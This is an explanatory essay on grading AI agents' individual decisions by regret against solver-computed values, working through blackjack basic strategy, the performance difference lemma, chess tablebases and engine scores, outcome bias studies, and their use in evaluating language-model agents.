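# Grading AI agents' decisions with game solvers, and what to use when no solver exists

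## What does it mean to grade a decision rather than its result?

Decision grading judges the quality of each choice an agent makes, given what the agent could have known at the time. The agent can be a person, a game program, or a language model that acts in steps. Outcome grading, which is more common, scores the agent by the final result, such as money won or lost, or a task passed or failed. In some games, a program can calculate the average result to expect from every available action, so the grade for a choice is a number with a definite meaning. No such program exists for agents that repair software or navigate websites, so their evaluators rely on substitutes of varying quality.

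Blackjack is a simple example. The player tries to finish closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. A player who goes over (busts) loses immediately, even if the dealer busts later. The dealer follows a posted rule, usually to draw on 16 or less and stop on 17 or more (*Optimal Blackjack Strategy*). Suppose the player holds a ten and a six, and the dealer's visible card is a six. The player can stop (stand) or take another card (hit). In *Finding Blackjack's Optimal Strategy in Real-time and Player's Expected Win*, Solowiej (2008) calculated that in a two-deck game, standing loses 0.166 of the bet on average and hitting loses 0.414, so standing is better by about a quarter of a bet. Roughly, this is because a player who stands on 16 wins only if the dealer busts, which happens about 42% of the time, while a player who hits busts immediately on 61 of the 101 unseen cards.

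Suppose the dealer's hidden card is a ten and the next two cards in the deck are a five and a ten. If the player stands, the dealer has 16, must draw, gets the five and wins with 21. If the player hits, the five gives the player 21, and the dealer draws the ten and busts with 26. Standing is the right choice, but it loses a bet that hitting would have won. Standing in this position loses about 58 hands in 100, so outcome grading would mark the best available play as a failure more often than not.

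### Value and regret

The following terms come from decision theory and reinforcement learning. The situation, written $s$, is everything the agent can see that bears on the choice. Here, that means the player's two cards, the dealer's six, the rules, and the make-up of the deck. An action $a$ is one of the options available in that situation. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in every situation. The value of a situation is the average result to expect from it. This depends on how play continues, so a value is always defined for a particular policy.

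Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the average final result if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. Write $V^*(s)$ for the average result if the agent plays as well as possible from the start. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad \text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

In the hand above, $V^*$ is −0.166. Standing has a regret of zero, hitting has a regret of 0.249, and doubling the bet and taking exactly one card has a regret of 0.663. Regret is never negative, and it doesn't change when the dealer turns over the hidden card. Poker players call it EV (expected value) loss, and chess programs report a related quantity in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

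Regret also splits a result into the part the agent caused and the part the cards caused. The player who stood began at −0.17, gave up nothing, and lost another 0.83 to the order of the deck. The player who hit began at −0.17, gave up 0.25, and then gained a little over 1.4 from luck. Luck averages out to zero over many hands, so an agent's average total regret per game equals exactly how much less it earns than a perfect player would. This equality is the main reason to take per-decision regret seriously as a measure.

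Even in blackjack, the value of a choice depends on how the rest of the hand is played. *Exact Calculation of Expected Values for Splitting Pairs in Blackjack* (2019) defines that value as the expected win from making the choice and then finishing the hand by basic strategy, the standard published table of plays. Solowiej instead lets the player pick the best option after each new card, given the exact cards left in the deck. These are two reference policies, meaning policies against which an evaluator grades the agent, and in blackjack their values for the same choice differ only very slightly. In other domains, picking the reference policy is the main difficulty, because nobody knows the optimal one.

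### What results leave out

One reason to grade decisions, even though results are easier to collect, is that results are very noisy. To learn from wins and losses alone that standing beats hitting on that 16, a player would need about a hundred hands of each before the difference reached twice its standard error. With a ten and a two against the same dealer's six, standing is better by only 0.008 of a bet in Solowiej's table, and the number of hands needed rises past 100,000. A program that has the value of each choice can grade a decision the first time a player makes it.

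Chance also affects the results of language-model agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automated tests check the agent's fix. They ran each agent ten times on the whole benchmark under identical settings. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, which is as large as many of the improvements that developers announce. Results still varied when they set the model's sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. Scores on a single task can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports that a model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement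 task and 0.10 on another.

Repeating a task averages out noise in the results, but the results still don't show which step went wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. One agent retrieved the right table, a second overlooked a film in it, and three steps later the team answered five instead of six. The paper's method looks for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the attempt succeed. On 184 failed attempts that annotators had labelled, it found the exact step in 52.7% of cases with the best of three underlying models. Having a model read the whole record and name the step worked in 15 to 18% of cases. On 300 attempts from a newer benchmark, the method found the step in 80.3% of cases, but that benchmark's builders planted the errors, which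 are probably easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own. A table of values would make the search unnecessary, since it would give the regret for each step.

Then there is luck. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, examined 1,136 software repairs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky Passes": the agent had retried blindly, broken things it had already fixed, or never checked its work. The share ran from 0.5% for one model to 23.2% for another, so pass rates flatter some models a good deal more than others. I would not read "lucky" here in the blackjack sense, though

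Sahoo and colleagues scored each attempt by how closely it resembled other successful attempts at the same task and by how orderly it was, so a sound but unusual route can also lose points. Nobody computed the odds that those attempts would fail. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) makes the underlying point about games, where a poor decision still wins some hands and a record built on such wins is brittle.

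### Outcome bias

People find the distinction between a good decision and a good result easy to state but hard to apply. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The decision got an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, though their own ratings had shown the bias.

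Outcomes also affected ratings in the third experiment, where the gambles used a fair roulette wheel and raters were told that the chooser had no further information. This mostly answers the objection that the students suspected the physician of knowing something they didn't. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, raters scored his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. Ratings even depended on how declined gambles would have turned out. Taking the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

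The fifth experiment is the neatest because the better decision had the worse result. Another student picks between an ordinary deck and a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, and a red card wins money for both the student and the participant. The student tries the unknown deck and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which is evidence of a bad deck, than after a red one. Yet 13 of the 29 participants who saw the student win became more willing to let the student choose for them, and 1 became less willing. Among the 29 who saw the student lose, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

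Baron and Hershey separate this from hindsight bias, the tendency to think in retrospect that an outcome had been likely all along. Their raters knew the probabilities and still let the result in. Nor do they hold that results never matter. If a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision, and sometimes the only evidence there is. This seems to me

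an that outcome grading is most defensible exactly where nobody can compute the odds, which is the usual position of someone testing a language-model agent.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the effect in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Decisions that ended well received an average rating of 1.78, compared with 0.68 for those that ended badly, a larger gap than in the original study. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, a much smaller proportion than among the Pennsylvania students, and those 44 also rated the successes higher.

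AI judges, language models that score another agent's work, may have a similar weakness. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate the process agents followed to write software tests, with and without the verdict from running each test. Seeing the verdict made the judge about 10 percentage points more likely to score a good attempt above a bad one. Showing it the reference solution or hiding the raw tool outputs made no clear difference. The parallel with Baron and Hershey is loose because the verdict here carried real information about quality, but a score influenced by the result is no longer a separate measure of the process.

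### Which games can supply the grades

Whether a program can compute $Q^*$ depends first on what the players can see. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every player knows the full position and everything that led to it. In a game of imperfect information, such as poker, some of this information is hidden, so an agent has to act on beliefs about what the other players hold.

It also depends on how completely someone has solved the game. The standard definitions, which cover two-player games without chance, distinguish three levels. An ultra-weak solution proves who wins from the starting position under perfect play, but it need not give any moves. Hex, a board game of connecting opposite sides, has an ultra-weak solution for every square board. The first player can force a win, because the first player could adopt any winning strategy the second player had. A weak solution gives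 a way to get the best achievable result from the start, whatever the opponent does. Jonathan Schaeffer's team produced one for checkers in 2007, after 18 years of computation, and showed that both sides can guarantee a draw. A strong solution gives the best play from every legal position, and Connect Four on its standard board has one.

Grading needs something close to a strong solution, because agents make mistakes that lead to positions a perfect player would never enter. The weak solution of checkers guarantees the opponent at least a draw against a bad move, but it doesn't necessarily show whether that move turned the draw into a loss, which a grader needs to know.

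A solver computes the best policy for a game, either exactly or to a known approximation. Kingston and colleagues used one to grade language models in five small games with hidden information, two of them miniature forms of poker. Even an opponent who knew the solver's policy and played perfectly against it could gain no more than 0.013% of the largest payoff. An engine plays very strongly, but its valuations are estimates with no proven error bound. In chess, graders can use exact solver tables for every position with seven or fewer pieces, but they depend on engines for the rest of the game.

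Chess has an opponent and no hidden information, and it is difficult because the game is so large. Poker has an opponent and hidden cards, so the value of a bet depends on how the other player would respond with hands the agent cannot see. Poker solvers deal with this by computing an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Blackjack has one decision-maker, who faces known odds. One of the dealer's cards lies face down, but *Quantization of Blackjack* (2020) notes that the dealer has no choice of strategy and draws mechanically. The hidden card therefore can't inform anyone's decision, and Solowiej's calculation treats it as if it were still in the deck.

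## Why does the method work so cleanly in blackjack?

A blackjack dealer only follows the house rules, so we can calculate the odds of each possible dealer total and use them to work out the player's best move.

The American soldiers Roger Baldwin, Wilbert Cantey, Herbert Maisel and James McDermott spent eight months working out a blackjack strategy with Army desk calculators, according to GGB News' *Blackjack Groundbreaker Baldwin Dies*, and published it in a statistics journal in September 1956. The basic strategy that casino players still memorise goes back to that paper.

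### Working backwards from the dealer

A player with a ten and a six against a dealer's ten faces what *Hard 16 vs Dealer 10* calls the closest decision on the chart. With an infinite deck, a common simplification, the odds of the next card never change. Each of the thirteen ranks then has a 1 in 13 chance of being drawn, and four of them count as ten.

The calculation works backward from the end of the hand. A dealer on 16 must draw, and busts on eight of the thirteen ranks, or 61.5% of the time. A dealer on 15 busts immediately on seven ranks, while an ace leads to 16, where the chance of busting is already known, so the overall chance is 58.6%. The same step gives 55.4% for a dealer on 14, 52.0% on 13 and 48.3% on 12. With a ten showing, the dealer has already checked that the hidden card isn't an ace, since that would end the hand. That leaves twelve possible ranks, and only two to six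 force the dealer to draw. Averaged over all twelve, the dealer busts 23.0% of the time. The same method gives the odds of the dealer's other final totals: 12.1% each for 17, 18 and 19, 37.1% for 20 and 3.7% for 21.

A player who stands on 16 wins when the dealer busts and loses otherwise, which comes to −0.5404 of a bet. A player who hits gets one of five useful cards or busts. An ace makes 17, which is worth −0.420 against those dealer odds. A two makes 18 (−0.178), a three makes 19 (0.063), a four makes 20 (0.555) and a five makes 21 (0.963). The other eight ranks lose the bet. So

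$$Q^*(16,\text{hit}) = \tfrac{1}{13}\left(-0.420 - 0.178 + 0.063 + 0.555 + 0.963 - 8\right) = -0.5398.$$

Hitting is better by 0.0006. The published table in *Infinite Blackjack* has the same two values.

Lower totals are no harder to solve, even though the player may want to draw again. The value of hitting 12 is the average of the best values at the totals it can lead to, and a program that starts from the high totals has already calculated those. Aces can count as 1 or 11, which only complicates the order of the calculations. Programmers call this procedure dynamic programming. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (Song, 2026) used it to solve 4,600 situations, including those after splitting pairs, in under a tenth of a second.

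Baldwin's group wrote the choice between drawing and standing as one equation, which Ford's *Summary of "The Optimum Strategy in Blackjack"* reproduces. Let $T$ be the dealer's final total and $J$ the player's total after drawing. For a player on 16 or less, two of its terms vanish and it reduces to

$$E_{\text{draw}} - E_{\text{stand}} = 2P(T<J\le 21) + P(T=J\le 21) - 2P(T>21)\,P(J>21).$$

The last term is what the player loses by drawing and busting in hands where the dealer would have bust too. For 16 against a ten, it is 0.2828. Drawing also gains the player 0.2242 from totals that beat the dealer's and 0.0592 from ties. The gains and the loss nearly cancel, leaving the 0.0006.

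Doubling the bet in the same position is a much bigger mistake. The player gets the same single card with twice as much at stake, for an expected result of −1.0797, so the error costs about 0.54 of the original bet, roughly 900 times the cost of standing instead of hitting. The ratio is even larger with the six-deck figures in *Hard 16 vs Dealer 10*, which are −0.5403 for hitting, −0.5404 for standing and −1.0807 for doubling.

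### Thorp and the cards already dealt

The mathematician Edward Thorp read the soldiers' paper before a trip to Las Vegas in 1958. UCI Libraries' *a winning hand* recounts that he played his first blackjack with the strategy copied onto a palm-sized card. He then programmed an IBM 704 at MIT to redo the calculation with fewer approximations. Thorp's *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One* (1961) puts the player's expected result with a full deck at −0.21% of the bet, compared with the −0.62% calculated by Baldwin's group.

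The bigger change was that Thorp's program accepted any set of cards. A casino deals several hands before it reshuffles, so a player who remembers the cards already dealt knows something about those that remain. With all four fives gone, the player's expectation rises to +3.29%, because a five turns every dealer total from 12 to 16 into one the dealer can stop on. With all four aces gone, the expectation falls to −2.72%.

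Thorp's simplest winning system follows directly. The player bets the minimum until the fives are gone, then bets heavily and plays by a table computed for a deck without fives. The chance to bet heavily comes up in only 3.5 to 10% of deals. Thorp also found that the values depend almost linearly on the proportion of tens left, and a player who tracks that proportion has the advantage almost half the time. His book *Beat the Dealer* brought card counting to the public in 1962.

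A deck has about 34 million subsets that differ under the rules. That was far too many for Thorp to solve, so he worked through only a selection. Solowiej's program takes seconds to solve whichever subset is in play.

Thorp also recognized that the method is not enough when the dealer may choose when to draw, as in the home version of the game. His program could still find the best reply to any fixed dealer strategy, but playing against a dealer who can choose a strategy requires game theory, as poker does.

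### Why the regrets add up

The equality between an agent's average total regret and its shortfall against perfect play follows from a result that Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) and that researchers now call the performance difference lemma. For a game that ends after at most $T$ decisions, and an agent with policy $\pi$, it says

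$$V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{regret}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s_1)$ is what the agent earns on average, and the average on the right runs over the situations the agent itself gets into.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $r_t$ be the payoff that follows decision $t$, and let the value be zero once the game is over. By definition, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the regret at step $t$ is the average of $V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$. Add these up over the game:

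$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})\right)\right] = V^*(s_1) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

Each $V^*(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a minus sign and once, at the next step, with a plus sign. These terms cancel, as in any telescoping sum, leaving only the first value and the payoffs, which average $V^{\pi}(s_1)$. The luck of the cards is the difference between $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$ and its average, so it averages to zero here, and evaluators can also subtract it from results directly.

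Kakade and Langford stated the lemma for tasks that may go on forever, with later rewards discounted; *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) gives a version for tasks of fixed length. Both versions cover any pair of policies, so the reference policy need not be optimal. If it isn't, some "regrets" can be negative, because the agent may choose a better move than the reference policy would.

A game with two decisions illustrates the lemma. The agent can take a guaranteed 1 or continue. If it continues, it chooses between a coin that pays 3 on heads and a die that pays 6 on one face. The coin pays 1.5 on average and the die pays 1, so the best policy is to continue and pick the coin, for an average of 1.5.

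Suppose an agent chooses at random at both points. Half the time it takes the 1, and half the time it continues and gets 1.25 on average. Its overall average is therefore 1.125, which is 0.375 below the best possible average of 1.5. Taking the sure 1 has a regret of 0.5 and happens in half of games, so it contributes 0.25. Choosing the die also has a regret of 0.5 but happens in only a quarter of games, so it contributes 0.125. The two contributions sum to 0.375, the same as the gap.

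Each decision has to be valued as if the agent will play perfectly afterwards, because its later mistakes are counted separately. If going on were instead valued at 1.25, which is what it is worth to this agent because it will choose at random again, taking the 1 would look like a mistake of only 0.25. The regrets would then average 0.25 in total, and a third of the gap would be missing. An agent that picks the die has a regret of 0.5 even if it rolls the winning face and collects 6, the largest prize in the game.

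### What the "correct" move depends on

Even in blackjack, the best move depends on some assumptions, most obviously the table rules. Some casinos let a player surrender, which means giving up half the bet to end the hand. Surrendering is worth exactly −0.5 bets, so with 16 against a dealer's ten it beats hitting by 0.04. Hitting that hand is therefore correct only at tables that don't allow surrender.

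Rules also change a perfect player's expected return. *Blackjack*, a set of online notes on simulating the game, quotes figures from the Wizard of Odds, a gambling mathematics site. With one deck, a dealer who stands on soft 17 (a 17 with an ace counted as 11), and doubling allowed after a split, the player gains 0.18% on average. With six decks, a dealer who hits soft 17, and no doubling after a split, the player loses 0.76%. If two agents played at these different tables, the difference in their winnings would partly reflect the rules.

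The method also makes a less visible assumption about what the agent may know. Basic strategy usually treats every 16 alike, but Blackjack Odds Trainer's *Do You Hit 16 Against a 10?* points out that a player should stand against a ten on a 16 made of three or more cards, because the hand has used up small cards that would have helped. A card counter should also stand whenever the remaining deck is neutral or rich in tens. The counter's stand is a mistake when graded against basic strategy, but when graded against the exact deck, the basic-strategy player's hit is the mistake. Each grade is correct for the information it assumes, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the situation $s$ includes the cards already dealt.

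The best action also depends on the player's aim. Under infinite-deck odds, standing on 16 against a dealer's ten wins 23.0% of hands, while hitting wins only 20.0%. Hitting still gives a better average result because it also ties 5.9% of the time and so loses less often. But a player who needs to win the last hand of a tournament, where a tie is useless, should stand.

Bet size raises the same issue. Song simulated players who followed the best strategy without counting cards, each starting with 10,000 units and playing 5,000 hands. None of those who bet 1 unit a hand went broke. Those who bet 100 went broke an average of 0.43 times per trial, yet their mean profit was reported as 1,693 units. Refills seem enough to explain this profit, though Song mentions survivorship bias. The simulation restored a ruined player's bankroll to 10,000 units, and an average of 0.43 refills per trial more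 than covers the losses.

A card counter with a real advantage who tries to maximise average winnings will stake the whole bankroll on every favourable deal, and sooner or later lose all of it. The Kelly criterion instead maximises the bankroll's long-run growth rate, by setting the stake at the advantage divided by the variance of the result. With Thorp's 3.29% advantage and a typical variance of about 1.3, the stake is roughly 2.5% of the bankroll. To grade by regret with such an aim, the evaluator replaces money with whatever the agent is supposed to maximise, adds the bankroll to the situation, and solves the game again.

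### Counting errors and pricing them

The simplest score from a strategy table is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the agent made the listed move. It counts standing on 16 against a ten and doubling on it as one error each, though the second gives up hundreds of times as much expected value. It is also least reliable when decisions are close, since a rule change or one extra card can change the listed move. Regret barely changes in those cases because the two moves are worth nearly the same, whichever is better.

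Song's main experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. Song had three learning programs play blackjack with no knowledge of the strategy, then compared what they learned with the exact solution. After each batch of hands, REINFORCE shifts its policy towards actions that did better than usual. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tries many random policies and keeps the best fifth. SPSA slightly changes all the policy's settings at once and checks whether results improve.

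| Method | Agreement with best play | Average regret per situation | Shortfall per hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | 46.4% | 0.257 | 0.045 |
| CEM | 39.5% | 0.302 | 0.329 |
| SPSA | 38.6% | 0.307 | 0.416 |

REINFORCE agreed with the best play only seven percentage points more often than CEM, but CEM lost about seven times as much per hand relative to perfect play. The middle column measures the size of each error, but it differs little between the programs because it gives all 4,600 situations equal weight, including hands that a player reaches only after splitting a pair several times. The lemma weights each regret by how often the agent gets into that situation. REINFORCE had evidently learned the common hands but still played the rare ones badly.

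Song warns that an agent can earn an acceptable average while making serious mistakes in rare situations, and REINFORCE's worst single error cost almost three bets. Anyone who expects those situations to become more common should also look at the unweighted regrets.

Song's benchmark puts perfect play at −0.0016 of a bet per hand, while *Infinite Blackjack* gives −0.0051 for what appear to be the same rules, so at least one of these supposedly exact numbers is wrong. A simulation of 100,000 hands in Song's paper gave −0.0048, but its standard error of nearly 0.004 is too large to distinguish between them. The discrepancy is far too small to affect the ranking of the three programs.

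### Language models at the table

Basic strategy is surely in language models' training data, so blackjack tests whether they apply a known table consistently more than whether they can work one out. Finxter's *Stop Testing LLMs with Poetry* describes such a test, built by the programmer Thomas Taylor. It records how often a model picks the basic-strategy move and, separately, how its bankroll changes. A model that picks more correct moves can still lose more money, partly through luck and partly because one bad double may cost more than several small mistakes. The article also reports that the models' mistakes followed patterns, so one might double too often and another might surrender hands it should play. It gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large those tendencies are or whether current models still have them.

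Wolff's student project *gAImble* (2025) set out to test whether GPT, Gemini and Claude did more than 2% better or worse than an average player, who wins 42% of hands. This is outcome grading, and it needs a large sample. If the 2% means percentage points, each model would have to play about 2,400 hands before a difference of that size reached twice its standard error. Win rate is also the wrong target for a player who cares about money, as 16 against a ten shows.

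The closest measured comparison for recent models comes from outside blackjack. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding job with 46 possible situations, few enough for dynamic programming to find the best move in each. Always making the best move takes an average of 29.94 minutes per task. Claude Opus 5.5, choosing quickly, picked the best move in 54% of situations and averaged 32.96 minutes. Claude Opus 5, an older model that reasoned before each choice, picked it in 59% and averaged 32.21 minutes. Opus 5.5 missed the best move in nearly half the situations but took only about 10% longer than the optimum, so its agreement rate alone would have made it look much worse than it was.

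In the same experiment, Opus 5.5 also estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes, and a solver computed a strategy from those estimates. That strategy matched the optimum of 29.94 minutes. At least in this small world, which Claude had written, the model's estimates were evidently accurate enough, and it lost time in turning them into choices. Finxter recommends the same division of labour for blackjack, with the strategy table in code for the model to call.

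The 29.94 minutes is the best score only for an agent without access to the simulation's hidden variables. A controller with access to them needs 18.82 minutes. Similarly, a blackjack player who could see the dealer's hidden card would do better than any strategy table.

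## How do chess engines grade moves, and what do the numbers mean?

Chess involves no chance, so with perfect play from both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. The exact value of a move can therefore only be 1, ½ or 0 points. Tablebases, the solver tables for positions with seven or fewer pieces, contain these exact values. For positions with more pieces, graders use engine scores, which look more precise than win, draw or loss but have a much less definite meaning.

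### Exact grades in the endgame

A tablebase is calculated backward, like a blackjack table. The program starts from checkmates and works back one move at a time. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. All remaining positions are draws. Some tablebases also store the number of moves to mate, but a slow win scores the same point as a quick one, so the regret of a move is always 0, ½ or 1.

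Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to study when people blunder. They took about 200 million amateur games from an online chess server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players, and kept every position with at most six pieces. They dropped positions in which the player to move was already lost, since no move could worsen the result. That left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They decided against using an engine because it may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-scored move an error.

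Their measure of difficulty is the blunder potential $\beta$, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A player who moved at random would blunder with probability $\beta$. Real players do much better, and a simple formula describes roughly how much better. If a player is $c$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, the blunder rate is

$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

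The best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the amateurs and $c \approx 100$ for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

Difficulty mattered more than skill. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the amateurs' blunder rate by more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it, although a player with a 600-point advantage wins almost every game. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91 per game. Players rated around 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to tell blunders from sound moves in a sample with equal numbers of each. It got 73% right from the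 blunder potential alone, 55% from the two players' ratings and 53% from the time left on the clock. When they held the position fixed, it got 62% right from the player's rating alone. So skill does affect blunders, but differences between positions hide most of its effect.

In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. Deliberate risk-taking can't explain this, because the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw. Players who thought longer about a move also blundered more, presumably because people take longer when they don't know what to do.

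However, exact grades don't measure how hard a move is to answer. If two moves both keep the draw, a tablebase gives them the same value, even if most people would answer one of them incorrectly.

### From centipawns to winning chances

A chess engine such as Stockfish searches possible continuations to a chosen depth, measured in plies (one ply is a single move by one player). It estimates the value of the position at the end of each line, then works backward, assuming both sides choose their best moves. The result is a score in centipawns, where +100 is an advantage of roughly one pawn. A sacrifice that gains an advantage only after fifteen plies can look like a blunder in a twelve-ply search, so a grade means little unless the evaluator also states the engine, its version and the depth.

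Centipawn loss is the score of the engine's best move minus the score of the move played. A player who loses 0, 20, 0 and 100 centipawns on four moves has an average centipawn loss of 30.

This looks like regret, but chess pays out in points rather than pawns. The equality between total regret and the shortfall in results holds only when both use the same unit. Lichess, a free chess site, explains that losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position and almost irrelevant in one that is already won or lost. The site therefore converts a score of $c$ centipawns into a chance of winning:

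$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1\right).$$

The curve is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides, so the same loss of 100 centipawns costs less and less as the lead grows:

| Score before | Score after | Win% before | Win% after | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −100 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| +300 | +200 | 75.1 | 67.6 | 7.5 |
| +800 | +700 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 2.1 |

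Average centipawn loss treats all three rows as equal, so it is unfair to players who are often far ahead and give up about a pawn's worth of advantage to simplify the game.

The conversion depends on who is playing. At +100, the Lichess curve gives 59%. According to a post on the site's forum, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, Stockfish's documentation equates the same score with a 50% chance of winning and nearly a 50% chance of drawing, for an expected score of about 75%. The figures probably differ because strong engines rarely lose an advantage, while people often do. Each figure is a value under a policy that plays the rest of the game imperfectly. Losses in Win% are a sensible summary of a game, but they don't add up exactly to the points a player gave away.

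Many sites now report an "accuracy" percentage based on winning chances instead of centipawn loss. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* notes that accuracy has no single agreed formula, so 90% on one site may not be equivalent to 90% on another.

### Judging the champions by their moves

Researchers can use engines to compare players who never met. Guid and Bratko (*Computers choose*, 2006) ran the engine Crafty on more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches, covering the fourteen champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss. Kramnik had the lowest average loss in a single match, 9 centipawns per move in London in 2000.

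Capablanca liked simple positions, which offer fewer chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko therefore estimated how complex each position was and calculated how the champions would have done if all had faced equally complex ones. With that adjustment, Kramnik came first. They also found that the share of best moves is a poor measure on its own, because players find the best move much more often when it is far better than the second-best. As with a blackjack strategy table, choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal options lowers the agreement rate but barely hurts the player's expected result.

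Crafty searched only 12 plies, and its rating of about 2620 was lower than those of many champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the study measured who played most like Crafty. The study's method would rank Crafty itself as the best player, above much stronger engines. Riis cited a bishop move that Garry Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001, which may have been the only winning move. Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not rank it among its twenty best moves.

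Riis also raised an objection that using a stronger engine would not resolve. In a drawn position, all moves that keep the draw are equally good against perfect play. Ranking them further means judging which is most likely to make the opponent go wrong, and that depends on the opponent.

Guid and Bratko replied to the complaint about Crafty's strength with a small calculation. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability $p$, the engine finds it with probability $p_c$, and each spreads its errors evenly over $n$ inferior moves. The engine will then credit the player with the best move at a rate of

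$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}.$$

With $p_c = 0.7$ and $n = 10$, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time receive scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the player who is only as strong as the engine gets no advantage from matching its strength.

The calculation assumes that the engine's errors are independent of the player's, which Riis disputed. If the strongest player's positions were so deep that the engine found the best move in only 55% of them, that player would score about 50% and rank below the second-strongest player. Whether this happens in practice would have to be tested on real games.

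To test this, Guid and Bratko's later paper, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, repeated the analysis with Crafty at every depth from 2 to 12 plies, and with three stronger engines. Capablanca stayed ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Steinitz, with every engine and at every depth. Across 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. This is good evidence that even a weak engine can detect large differences between players. The order of players who are closer together can depend on the engine. Crafty put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov at all depths, but the stronger engine Rybka 3 reversed them, and Bobby Fischer did much better under Rybka than under Crafty.

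The scores also depended on the engine. Ten engine versions, all searching 12 plies, scored one position from a 1914 game between −35 and +20 centipawns. An average loss of 9 centipawns measured with Crafty therefore can't be compared with an average from another program.

*Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes a later study that used far more computing power. Jean-Marc Alliot used a cluster of 640 processors to analyse over two million positions from 26,000 games by world champions. He then used the results to predict scores for matches that never took place, such as 57 to 43 for Magnus Carlsen against Vasily Smyslov.

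### Fitting a model of skill

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) had Rybka 3 evaluate almost every legal move in each position, because the alternatives determine how hard the choice is. Earlier studies had looked only at the engine's best move and the move played. If five moves are about equally good and the rest are terrible, a strong player should choose each of the five about 20% of the time, and playing the engine's fourth-ranked move is hardly a failure.

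Their model gives the probability $p_i$ that a player chooses move $i$, where $p_0$ is the probability of the engine's first choice and $\delta_i$ is how much worse move $i$ is:

$$p_i = p_0^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^{c}\right)}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

Each player has two parameters. A player with a low $s$ (sensitivity) notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high $c$ (consistency) reliably avoids bad moves. Regan and Haworth fitted both parameters to games between opponents with nearly equal ratings.

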